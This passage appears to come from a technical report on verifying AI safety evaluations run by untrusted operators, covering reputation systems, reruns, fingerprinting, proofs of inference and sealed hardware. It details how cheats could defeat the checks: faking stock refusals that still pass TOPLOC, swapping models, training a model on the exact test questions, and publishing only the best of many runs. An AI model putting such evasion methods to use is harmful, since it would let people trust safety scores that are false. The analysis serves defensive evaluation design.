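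The researchers then added 300 false identities. They counted a decision as correct if it matched the decision that a public set of test images would have led to. Decisions were correct 84.2 percent of the time with reputation-weighted voting, 62.8 percent when each new identity had to solve a five-second puzzle, and 47.6 percent when votes were weighted by a fixed initial stake.

Reputation was compared with fairly weak versions of both rival methods. A single processor could solve 300 five-second puzzles in 25 minutes, and the stake stayed the same however its owner behaved. The figures come from single runs, so they have no margin of error. The paper also describes the false identities as 30 percent of the network in one place and as added to 1,000 honest nodes in another, which would make them 23 percent. Reputation probably did help here, but nearly one decision in six was still wrong.

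Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only attackers who behaved badly from the start. An attacker could instead behave well until it had earned enough trust, which they call "reputation farming". Under their formula, a node needs only 20 successful contributions, with no failures, to raise its reputation from a newcomer's 0.5 to 0.97. A node with a long perfect record would have to fail 14 times in a row before its reputation fell below 0.5. The system also bars new identities from the most important votes for 100 rounds, but this would only delay the attacker. A developer that cares about a single verdict could cheat once and keep nearly all of its reputation.

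Reputation also requires a reliable way to tell good work from bad. The image classifier's output could be checked against labeled pictures. Jia and colleagues say open-ended tasks would need another method, such as a language model as judge, and that extending their guarantee to such tasks would be difficult.

### Hardware keys and proof of personhood

Hardware identity ties each identity to a key that a manufacturer has built into a chip, so an attacker needs a separate device for each identity. It excludes people whose machines lack a suitable chip, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer. The keys don't show who owns the devices, so a developer with thousands of chips could still appear as thousands of operators, and could register them gradually under different names.

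*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes a design that combines device checks with deposits and pays only for new contributions to a shared model. Onobhayedo and Oamen have not built it. Under this design, splitting one contribution among 100 identities would earn nothing extra. This could discourage people from creating identities to collect more rewards, but it wouldn't discourage a developer who wants a favorable verdict and doesn't care about the reward.

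Proof of personhood gives each person one identity, for example after a meeting in person or a biometric scan. An attacker then has to recruit real people. The method excludes people who can't attend or who refuse the scan, and it makes anonymity harder for evaluators who need it. Somebody also has to run the meetings or scanners and keep duplicates out.

A rich attacker can pay people to register and hand over their accounts, or to vote as instructed. In the example with 100 honest nodes, 100 recruits would give the attacker an even chance of a majority. A large developer could easily afford to pay that many people. An attacker could also recruit them over a year to avoid a suspicious jump in membership.

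### Different people with the same paymaster

A perfect identity check would establish only that a hundred evaluators are a hundred different people. They could still work for the same company, depend on the same funder or have bet on the same result. If 30 of 100 genuine members took money from the developer, those 30 would hold a majority on about 12 percent of seven-person panels.

Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 disputes decided by UMA's voters and found that in 36 of them, people with active bets on the market had voted on its outcome. Their votes matched their bets every time. This does not prove that they voted dishonestly, because somebody who believes the answer is "yes" would bet and vote that way too. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the potential conflicts were too small to matter. Polymarket said that penalties for incorrect votes gave voters a strong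 reason to be honest, but the same vote determines which votes count as incorrect.

Approving members in advance doesn't remove the problem either. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose AUDITOPUS, a method for auditing closed models jointly. It admits only identified auditors and so excludes Sybil attacks by assumption, but its designers still expect that some auditors may secretly work for the model's provider, as employees, contractors or paid affiliates.

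A network that wants independent evaluators therefore has to ask who employs and funds them, and exclude those with a stake in the result. This works only if the network knows who the evaluators are and someone has the power to investigate false answers. Where a rerun can settle disputes, the network could also use conflicting interests by reserving a place on each panel for one of the developer's competitors. The competitor would have an incentive to look for real mistakes, and the rerun would expose a false accusation.

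## Can an evaluation be checked by running it again?

Anyone with suitable hardware can check an evaluation of an open-weight model by running it again with the same questions, software and settings. The simplest check is to repeat the whole test and compare the answers word for word. This often fails with language models, because two machines can give different answers even when both run the test correctly. Engineers can either make every machine produce identical results or use checks that tolerate small differences.

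### Why honest machines differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, for a total of 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics cards split long sums among many processors, and different cards split them differently.

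A language model gives every possible next token a score. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference between two machines can lead them to pick different tokens, and each machine then continues from a different text.

A model can answer the same request differently even on a single machine. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the graphics card adds numbers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changing server load as the main reason answers vary, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature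 zero produced 80 different outputs.

These differences can affect test scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9 percent. An evaluator could therefore pick a configuration that raises the score, and anyone who copied it could reproduce the result. Running the test on several configurations would show how much the score depends on them.

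Some differences come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the current date, so a rerun the next day uses a different prompt. Cooper and colleagues found that the changed date alone could cause up to 37.6 percent of prompts to get different answers on different cards.

The model file can also differ. People often run a compressed copy that someone else made from the original weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) found that an outsider can't reliably rebuild such a copy exactly without the compression settings, details of the software build and a file of calibration data. A research group should therefore publish a hash of the exact file it tested. Others can use the hash to check that they are testing the same file, but it doesn't show that the file came from the original model.

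### Making machines calculate in the same order

Gensyn's RepOps software makes different graphics cards add numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains how it does this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation. Each number in the resulting matrix is a separate sum. The card can compute many of these sums at once, but RepOps fixes the order in which it adds the terms within each sum.

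This uses less of the card's ability to work in parallel, so it takes longer. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 58 percent longer on an A100, a data-center card, and 218 percent longer on the smaller T4. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 98 percent longer on a larger A100.

The version that Arun and colleagues tested ran on one graphics card at a time. It used 32-bit numbers because graphics cards follow the common arithmetic standard most consistently at that precision. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 32 gigabytes in this format, twice as much as in the usual 16-bit format. A 32-bit test also differs slightly from the way most people run the model.

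Methods for making a model's answers reproducible are getting faster. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse stores weights as 16-bit numbers and converts them to 32 bits only during the calculation. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that made it rare, but not impossible, for repeated runs to give different answers. ReproFuse's matrix multiplications gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia cards, but it does not control the order of calculations in other parts of the model, so it cannot guarantee that whole answers will match.

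### How Verde settles a disagreement

With reproducible software, a research group can send its test to two operators and use Verde, the protocol behind Gensyn's Judge, to settle any disagreement without rerunning the whole test. This approach is called refereed delegation, and it works as follows:

1. Each operator sends the referee a hash of its final result. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
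2. If they differ, each operator sends hashes of its intermediate results at several points in the job. The referee finds the last point at which they match.
3. The operators rerun the part after that point and send more closely spaced hashes. They repeat this until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one step, such as producing a single token.
4. Each operator sends hashes describing every operation within that step, including its inputs and output. The referee finds the first operation where the two descriptions differ.
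5. If the operators disagree about which operation to perform or what its inputs were, the referee checks the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that operation.

Suppose one operator runs the model on a dangerous request and reports that it complied, while a second operator submits a stock refusal instead. The second operator can run the real model and send correct hashes for most of the calculation, but at some step it has to claim that the model's highest-scoring token was "Sorry" when it was "Sure". The referee can recompute that step and expose the false claim.

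Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes. The operators do most of the computing. Two operators running the 8-billion-parameter model with RepOps would together use about four times as much computing time as one ordinary run. Even so, the 1,000-question test would take little computing time.

Verde guarantees a correct result only if at least one operator is honest. If all the operators return the same false result, no dispute arises and the referee accepts it. If they return different false results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one. If an attacker holds half of a network's identities, two operators drawn at random will both belong to the attacker about a quarter of the time. The group could avoid relying on random selection by running one copy itself or asking a known critic of the developer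 to run one.

### TOPLOC's fingerprints

Other methods check results on ordinary software by allowing for small rounding differences. They are also much faster than a full rerun. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but a checker who already has the answer can run all its tokens through the model in parallel. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' machines, reports that such checks can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answers.

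INTELLECT-2 used a method called TOPLOC, designed by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (*TOPLOC*, 2025). For every 32 tokens, the operator records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer and where they occur. Large numbers are less sensitive to rounding than small ones. TOPLOC packs this record into a fingerprint of 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the numbers in that layer. Unlike a hash, the fingerprint still allows a useful comparison if the numbers have changed slightly.

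The checker runs the model on the finished text and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprint. It first compares each number's exponent, which gives its rough size as a power of two. Where the exponents match, it compares the remaining digits. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

| What differed between operator and checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
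|---|---|
| Only the graphics cards or parts of the software | 28 at most |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | 67 at least |
| A hidden instruction to avoid the topics of homelessness and poverty | 74 at least |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | 95 at least |
| The model | 125 at least |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests. It also detected when an operator used 16-bit calculations instead of the required 32-bit ones, but had more trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculations. Ong and colleagues expect slight changes to a model's training or prompt to be much harder to detect, which is a serious limitation for safety tests because a small amount of extra training might make a model refuse more often.

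A bigger problem is that the operator can make a valid fingerprint for text the model didn't write. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an operator can write any answer, run the real model on it once and record the resulting numbers. In the 1,000-question test, an operator could submit stock refusals this way, and every one would pass. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness, in which a cheaper model writes the answers and the real model only produces the fingerprints. INTELLECT-2 separately checked how operators had chosen the tokens.

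### Checking the choice of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR checks whether the model would have chosen each token in the answer. At temperatures above zero, the software chooses tokens partly at random, but if the operator and checker use the same random seed, the checker can repeat those choices and see which token should have come next. More than 98 percent of tokens match when the operator is honest. For the rest, Token-DiFR measures how far the operator's token scored below the expected one.

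Token-DiFR almost perfectly distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original after 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit compression of the model's working memory alone. With one Qwen model, differences between honest operators' graphics cards were large enough to hide a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The standard method detected that change only when the operator and checker used the same kind of hardware and software.

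A typed refusal would usually fail this check, because the checker would see that the model scored a different token higher. At temperature zero, the checker doesn't need a shared seed. However, Token-DiFR usually averages its measurements over many tokens. If a cheat replaced only 40 of 1,000 answers, the large differences in those answers could have little effect on the average. A checker should therefore also look for large differences within each answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that giving more weight to rare, large differences helped detect occasional faults.

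### Comparing a machine with its peers

Gaia is a network in which groups of machines offer the same model to the public. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a checker could spot a machine running the wrong model by comparing its answers with the other machines' answers. The checker doesn't need to run the model to do this.

Yuan and colleagues asked three models 20 factual questions, 25 times each. Another model turned each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, so that similar answers had similar numbers. They reported that the distance between different models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the spread of answers from the same model.

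These ratios greatly exaggerate how easy it is to tell the models apart. According to the paper's formulas, the distance combines the differences across all 1,536 numbers, while the spread is an average for a single number. Combining the spread across all 1,536 numbers too would make it about 39 times larger. The distance between models would then be only about 0.6 to 1.3 times the largest spread. Averages over 25 answers could still reveal the wrong model, but a single answer often could not.

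The comparison also assumes that most machines run the right model. If most ran the wrong one, the machines running the right one would look suspicious. Yuan and colleagues did not test different hardware or small updates to a model. Two models from the same family were already harder to tell apart than the others. Even a perfect check would show only which model a machine usually runs. An operator could run the right model for Gaia's questions and still write refusals by hand in someone else's safety test.

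### Why checkers may stop checking

All of these methods need someone to do the checking. If nearly every operator is honest, a checker can save money by approving everything without looking. Once enough checkers do this, operators can cheat safely. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this problem the verifier's dilemma in a study of blockchains, and found that miners can have good reason to accept blocks they haven't checked. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier’s Dilemma*, trace the problem in Ethereum to the lack of payment for checking.

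One remedy is to plant errors and pay checkers for finding them. A research group could mix false answers into the results it sends out for checking. A checker that approved them would reveal that it had not done the work.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that makes checkers prove they ran the model. Several checkers process the finished answer, and each publishes a hash of the numbers it calculated inside the model. After the checkers have published their hashes, the protocol chooses random positions at which they must reveal their numbers. A checker that skipped the work would be very unlikely to have the right ones.

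Under the suggested payment rule, each checker whose result agrees with the majority earns 6 units, and each of the others loses 2. An operator whose answer the checkers reject can appeal by paying 8 units for a larger panel to check it again, and gets the money back if the appeal succeeds. The rule should encourage honest operators to appeal and discourage dishonest ones from doing so, as long as most checkers across the network are honest.

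Wang and colleagues say that checking an answer takes about 1 percent as much work as producing it. They measured an average of 0.78 percent on a network of ten machines, but in their breakdown of the time for each request, verification takes 3.5 percent. By either figure, checking takes much less work than a full rerun.

VeriLLM detected more than 99 percent of attacks in each of four groups: compressed models, answers cut short, text from a smaller model, and lazy checking. Unlike TOPLOC, it compares the tokens in the answer with those the model would have chosen, so it should also catch most typed refusals. But it wrongly rejected 1.9 percent of honest results. If that rate applied to each answer separately, it would flag about 19 honest answers in a 1,000-question test.

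Wang and colleagues also say that one honest checker per task is enough. For that to be true, the checker would have to prove the mistake mathematically to the rest of the network, because the majority decides when there is no proof. In the same paper, they call such proofs impractical for large language models.

### How large a deposit deters cheating

Networks can save money by checking only a random sample of jobs and confiscating the deposits of operators they catch. Suppose the network checks a job with probability *p* and always catches a cheat when it checks. A cheat gains *g* if nobody checks and loses a stake of *S* if somebody does. On average, cheating earns

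(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *S*.

Cheating doesn't pay if this amount is negative, which means that

*S* > *g* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

If the network checks 5 percent of jobs, the stake has to be more than 19 times the gain from cheating. A stake that size is affordable when cheating only saves computing costs, but not when a developer offers a large bribe for a better score.

| Share of jobs checked | Stake needed to deter a $10 gain | Stake needed to deter a $1 million bribe |
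|---|---|---|
| 1% | $990 | $99 million |
| 5% | $190 | $19 million |
| 20% | $40 | $4 million |
| 50% | $10 | $1 million |

Few honest operators could deposit $19 million. At 5 percent annual interest, tying up that much for one day would cost about $2,600, while the test it secures costs about 8 cents at BeeNet's prices.

Checking a sample of answers from every job would work much better than checking a few whole jobs. Suppose a cheat replaces 40 of the 1,000 answers in a job and the network checks each answer with 5 percent probability. The chance of finding at least one false answer is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. If the cheat loses its whole deposit and the network cancels the score when it finds one false answer, a deposit of about $147,000 is enough to deter a $1 million bribe.

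But a network that confiscates deposits so readily needs a very accurate check. With VeriLLM's 1.9 percent error rate, a check of 50 answers would wrongly flag at least one honest answer about 62 percent of the time, if the errors were independent. A network could use the fast check to find suspicious answers and confirm each one with an exact rerun before confiscating a deposit.

A small evaluation may not need sampling. If checking the answers takes about 1 percent as much compute as generating them, the group can check all 1,000. It then doesn't need a stake to deter the operator, provided that it does the checking itself or trusts whoever does. If strangers do the checking, the developer can try to bribe them too.

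### Proof of Sampling and outside bribes

In *Proof of Sampling*, Zhang and Wang (2024) claim that random checks can make honesty the best choice for every operator in a network. In their protocol, one randomly chosen operator runs the job. With a fixed probability, the network has one or more other operators run it again. If the results differ, the network investigates and confiscates the stake of anyone who cheated.

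Their general formula includes the most an operator could gain by cheating when nobody checks. But when they apply it to AI inference, they set this gain equal to the normal fee for the job. This assumes the operator cheats only to avoid the cost of computing and that nobody outside the network cares about the result.

Suppose a job pays $12 and costs $10 to run, the network checks 5 percent of jobs, and the operators don't collude. Zhang and Wang's result requires a stake of more than $188. This is $2 less than the simple condition gives for a $10 gain, because a cheat who is caught also loses the $2 profit from honest work. If a developer adds a bribe of $1 million, the general formula requires a stake of about $19 million. With a stake of $188, an operator who took the bribe would gain about $950,000 on average.

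Collusion raises the required stake further. If the cheat controls 10 percent of the network and each check uses one other operator, one check in ten will go to the cheat's own machines, which raises the stake to about $21 million.

Proof of Sampling therefore works as claimed only when the stake is large enough to deter a node from taking the biggest bribe anyone might offer. Whoever sets the stake can't know that amount in advance, because the value of a good safety score depends on the developer's business and not on the price of the computing job. Zhang and Wang also assume that two nodes cheating independently never return the same result, but both might return the same stock refusal.

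In the AI version of the protocol, when two results differ, all operators vote on who cheated, and a decision requires a two-thirds majority. In a permissionless network, an attacker with many identities could influence that vote. Recomputing the disputed operation, as Verde does, would be safer.

### Evaluations that a rerun cannot settle

Outsiders cannot rerun a closed model because they don't have its weights. Karvonen and colleagues say their checks cannot verify closed models for outside users. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers rerun the stated model inside a secure enclave and compare the results, so outsiders would have to trust the enclave.

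Tests of AI agents that use live tools are also hard to repeat. If an agent searches the web, buys something or exchanges emails with a person, the same actions may lead to different results the next day. A checker can feed the recorded tool results back into an open-weight model and confirm that it takes the same actions. But, as with Gensyn's receipts, this wouldn't show that the tool results were genuine. An operator could have added a web page that warns the agent against a dangerous step. Tasks that run entirely on a saved copy of a computer system, such as fixing a bug in a fixed set of files, are much easier to repeat.

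A rerun also cannot settle whether an answer is dangerous help. Two experts may disagree about an answer that gives general information about a poison but leaves out the dose. Rerunning an AI judge would show only that the judge gave the reported score, not which expert is right.

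## Can a mathematical proof replace trust in the operator?

A mathematical proof can replace trust in the operator on only one question, whether a particular model produced a particular answer. The proof works even if the operator is anonymous, has no deposit at stake and controls every other machine in the network. It also works for closed models, which outsiders cannot rerun to check the answer. The cost of producing a proof has fallen sharply since 2024. A proved score can still mislead if the developer chooses which model to test or which results to publish.

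### What a proof establishes

The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that fits only those weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running the model with weights matching the commitment on the given input produces that output. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights. If the proof is also succinct, it is short, and checking it takes far less work than running the model.

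It may seem odd that anyone can check a long calculation without repeating it. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, mention an older and simpler method, which Freivalds published in 1977, for checking a matrix multiplication. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5, and uses them to combine the rows of the claimed result:

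2 × (19, 22) + 5 × (43, 50) = (253, 294).

Combining the rows of the first matrix in the same way gives (17, 24), and multiplying that by the second matrix also gives (253, 294). If the operator had changed the 50 to 51, the totals would not match. For large matrices, this check takes much less work than the multiplication. An operator who cannot predict the random numbers has almost no chance of passing the check with a false result. Zero-knowledge systems apply related random checks to every step of the model and hide the numbers involved.

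### From proved answers to a certified score

South and colleagues showed in 2024 how to turn proofs of single answers into a certificate for a whole evaluation:

1. The developer converts the model into a list of arithmetic rules. It publishes a hash of the weights and a key that anyone can use to check proofs.
2. The developer runs the model on every test item and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. It makes a proof for each answer. This is the slow part, but it can happen after the run.
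4. It combines the proofs into a certificate of the score.
5. Later, a user can pick any answer from the deployed model and challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced it.

The developer can build the certificate by publishing all the proofs and answers together. Readers can then calculate the score themselves and look for other problems, but competitors can also train a copycat model on the answers. Alternatively, the developer can make one further proof that all the others are valid and the scoring was correct, and reveal only the score. South and colleagues warn that a single score can hide problems. For example, a facial recognition system may be accurate overall but work much better on white and male faces.

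In the 1,000-question test, a certificate would expose an operator who typed stock refusals. It would also expose skipped questions if it covered a hash of the full question list. Grading is harder to include. If a second language model decides which answers count as dangerous help, its runs need proofs too, and a proof can't cover the decisions of human graders.

### How far the cost has fallen

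South and colleagues' system took 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, and each new token needed its own proof. At that rate, one machine would need 88 years to prove a million tokens.

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published the same year, could handle much larger models. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, it took 986 seconds to commit to the weights and 803 seconds to make each proof, according to Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PolyLink*. A thousand such proofs would take more than nine days.

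*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cut the proving time for the much smaller GPT-2 to about 22 seconds. An earlier system had needed about an hour on 128 virtual processors, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

Two systems from November 2026 went much further. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which keeps the weights secret. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) introduced a system for open-weight models. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them could leak a closed model's weights.

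| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 803 seconds per proof |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token request, on average |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

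Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though some of this gain probably comes from a newer graphics card. Proving an answer with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve's overhead is 72 to 94 times.

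### The price of proving 1,000 answers

If each question and its answer take about 1,000 tokens together, the running example has about a million tokens. At Sable's cost of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving the whole test would cost about $16 and take one graphics card a little over six hours. That is roughly 200 times what BeeNet would charge to generate the answers, but a small sum for a safety evaluation. To check every proof, a reader would have to download about 35 gigabytes and use one processor core for about 80 minutes.

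FlashProve would need about 2.6 hours on one H100, a data-center graphics card, after a one-time, 39-minute commitment to the weights. At $3 an hour for the card, both steps would cost about $10 in total. However, Solberg points out that each proof checks only one token by default, the model's top choice for what comes next. This would be enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers. For longer answers, an optional setting checks every token but doesn't require each one to be the model's top choice. The first few words often decide whether an answer is a refusal, so an evaluator would need to know exactly how much freedom this setting allows in choosing tokens.

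Both systems also prove the output of a modified model, because they replace the usual arithmetic with exact calculations on whole numbers to avoid rounding differences between machines. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original only 86.3 percent of the time. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick disagreed with the original on 6.8 percent of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

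These differences may matter less than they appear to. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Those tests don't measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, so a research group should run its safety test on both versions and compare the refusal rates before applying a proved score to the original.

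### Cheaper proofs with weaker guarantees

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks random parts of the computation instead of proving all of it. The operator records the numbers the model calculates on the way to its answer and commits to this record with a tree of hashes. The checker picks a few random paths through the model, from the output back to the input. The operator reveals the numbers and weights along those paths, and the checker confirms that they are consistent with each other and with the commitments.

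For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while Anchuri and colleagues measured 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. For 1,000 answers, the operator would need about six seconds instead of four and a half days. Checking was also faster, at 12 milliseconds instead of 2.4 seconds, but the proof was larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes.

In exchange, the checker gives up the near-certainty of a full proof, which rules out a false step anywhere in the computation. The lightweight method can miss a false step that lies off the chosen paths. Its security relies on the tendency of models that behave differently to have very different internal numbers, which makes a random path likely to reveal a substitute. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging a convincing record, and none worked. A copy of the model trained slightly further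 to refuse more often would be harder to detect, because its internal numbers might be very similar to the original's. The operator also reveals some weights with every answer, which the developer of a closed model may not accept.

Lim and Yong instead make full proofs of randomly chosen parts of the model. They split a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters into 163 parts, and the operator commits to all the numbers that pass between them. The operator must then prove the two parts that handle the input and the output, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9 percent. If an operator faked 40 of the 1,000 answers this way, and each answer was sampled separately, the chance of catching at least one fake would be about 53 percent.

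The random choice also has to come from someone other than the operator, after the operator has made its commitment. Otherwise, the operator can keep changing its commitment until the sample misses the false part. With GPT-2, each attempt took Lim and Yong only 12.5 milliseconds.

Song's FlashProve-Next also checks random samples. It keeps the weights secret and works with the ordinary version of a model instead of a whole-number substitute. But at its default settings, it may accept an answer even if almost half of the tokens break the model's rule for choosing them. This is reasonable for stopping providers from cheating to save money, because small changes save very little, but it is far too lenient for a safety test. If an operator changes the first word of an answer from "Sure" to "Sorry", the real model may then write the rest of the refusal itself. One false token in a thousand could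 therefore reverse the result, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

### Whether customers get the certified model

A certificate applies to one set of weights, and the developer chooses which set to commit to. The developer could certify a cautious version of its model and sell a less cautious one under the same name. Lim and Yong therefore recommend a separate check that the committed weights belong to the advertised model.

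South and colleagues' challenges address part of this problem. Each challenge checks only one answer, so if 1 percent of customers' answers came from a different model, 100 random challenges would have about a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The commitment also has to include any hidden instructions the developer adds to users' prompts, because these can change how often a model refuses.

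Hidden weights also let a developer cheat. Song describes the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a developer fills a large, publicly known model design with zeros or other trivial weights. The proofs are valid, but the model does much less computation than its size suggests. Valid proofs also would not reveal contamination, for example if the developer had trained the model to refuse exactly the 1,000 test questions.

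### Proved runs that nobody publishes

A developer can noticeably improve a score by publishing only the best of several runs, because models often choose words partly at random. Suppose the model has an 8 percent chance of complying with each of the 1,000 requests in each run. It would comply 80 times in an average run, but about 67 times in the best of ten runs and about 53 in the best of a thousand. The developer would need to prove only the run it published, and a thousand ordinary runs would cost about $80 at BeeNet's prices.

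An outside evaluator can prevent this trick by supplying the random seed after the developer has committed to the weights. Sable supports this by deriving its seed from a number that the client provides. The developer could still test several versions of the model, or several prompts, and leave out the worst scores.

Lim and Yong's rules for sampled proofs call for an independent service to record one commitment for each request before anyone knows which parts the operator must prove, tie every retry to the original request, and record missed deadlines. A public register of evaluations could work the same way. The developer would register the weights, settings and a hash of the questions before the test, so everyone could see if no result followed.

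A register cannot reveal practice runs done privately before registration. To prevent them, the evaluator must withhold the questions from the developer until the model's weights are fixed. Somebody also needs the authority to demand missing results, and Lim and Yong let whoever runs the service decide the penalty for refusing.

### Trust in the proof software

Faulty proof software could accept a false answer. FlashProve's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the security of its protocol. The team also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the faster checker used in practice on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

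Some proof systems also require parameters, and whoever generates them may learn a secret that lets them forge proofs. Lim and Yong generated their own for testing and say that a real service would need parameters from a trustworthy public process. An anonymous operator should therefore never supply its own parameters.

### Who can make the proof

Only someone who holds the weights can make a proof. For a closed model, that is normally the developer, which can run the test on its own machines and send out the proofs. A decentralized network isn't needed to run the test or to check the proofs, since anyone can check a FlashProve proof in about 21 seconds on a single processor thread. An outsider must still choose the questions, supply the seed and insist on publication.

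For an open-weight model, any node operator can make the proof alone. The network does not need a second, honest operator to check the result, and an attacker gains nothing from false identities. Several operators could also share the work. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a method that makes a separate proof for each layer of a model, so different machines can work on different layers at the same time. Rerunning the test takes less computation than making a proof, but it requires suitable hardware, so a proof is more useful to a journalist or regulator who has only a laptop and no reason to trust anyone in the network.

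## Can sealed hardware make an unknown operator trustworthy?

Sealed hardware can make an unknown operator's results trustworthy only if the operator can't tamper with the machine. In 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment can defeat leading designs. Sealed hardware is therefore much more convincing in a guarded data center than in a stranger's home or office.

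Sealed hardware could still help keep test questions secret. An operator who reruns a test or proves its answers has to see the questions, but a secure enclave aims to hide both the questions and the model's weights from the operator while the model runs.

### How enclaves and attestation work

The manufacturer of an enclave chip burns unique secret numbers into it, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who looks at the memory should see only scrambled data.

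Before the research group in the running example sends its 1,000 secret questions to a stranger's enclave, it needs to know which software will handle them. *Double Blind Evals* describes how it can find out:

1. The machine measures its software. As it starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. Together, the hashes identify everything from the firmware to the evaluation program.
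2. The chip signs the hashes. This signed statement is called an attestation. It also contains a new public key, which lets the group encrypt its questions for this particular enclave.
3. Outsiders rebuild the software. A hash identifies a program without showing what the program does. The software's developers therefore publish the source code in a form that always produces exactly the same file, and so the same hash. If someone substituted a different program, a single honest rebuilder could expose it.
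4. The group verifies the attestation before it releases any data. It checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and looks for a random number that it has just sent, which shows that the attestation is new.

If the checks pass, the operator should be unable to read the questions, swap the model or insert fake refusals, even though it supplies the machine. A further attestation can tie the final score to the model and the test.

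The group still has to trust the chipmaker. Intel and AMD keep the source code of their chips' lowest-level software secret, so outsiders can't rebuild it. The chipmaker also vouches for the signing keys. If those keys leaked, every other check would be worthless.

The approved software must also be secure. If it allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the attestation, and the group would still hold a valid attestation.

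### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that links an audit's result to the answers a model later gives its users. It has three steps:

1. The developer can compress the model inside an enclave, which is useful if the full model is too large to audit there. An attestation links the compressed copy to the original.
2. The developer and the auditor encrypt the model and the test and send them to a fresh enclave. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. A public log records an attestation that links this result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
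3. The developer also serves its users from an enclave, which shuts out any model whose hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score.

The third step would stop a developer from certifying one model and selling another. It covers every answer a user receives from the enclave, whereas South and colleagues' random challenges check only some.

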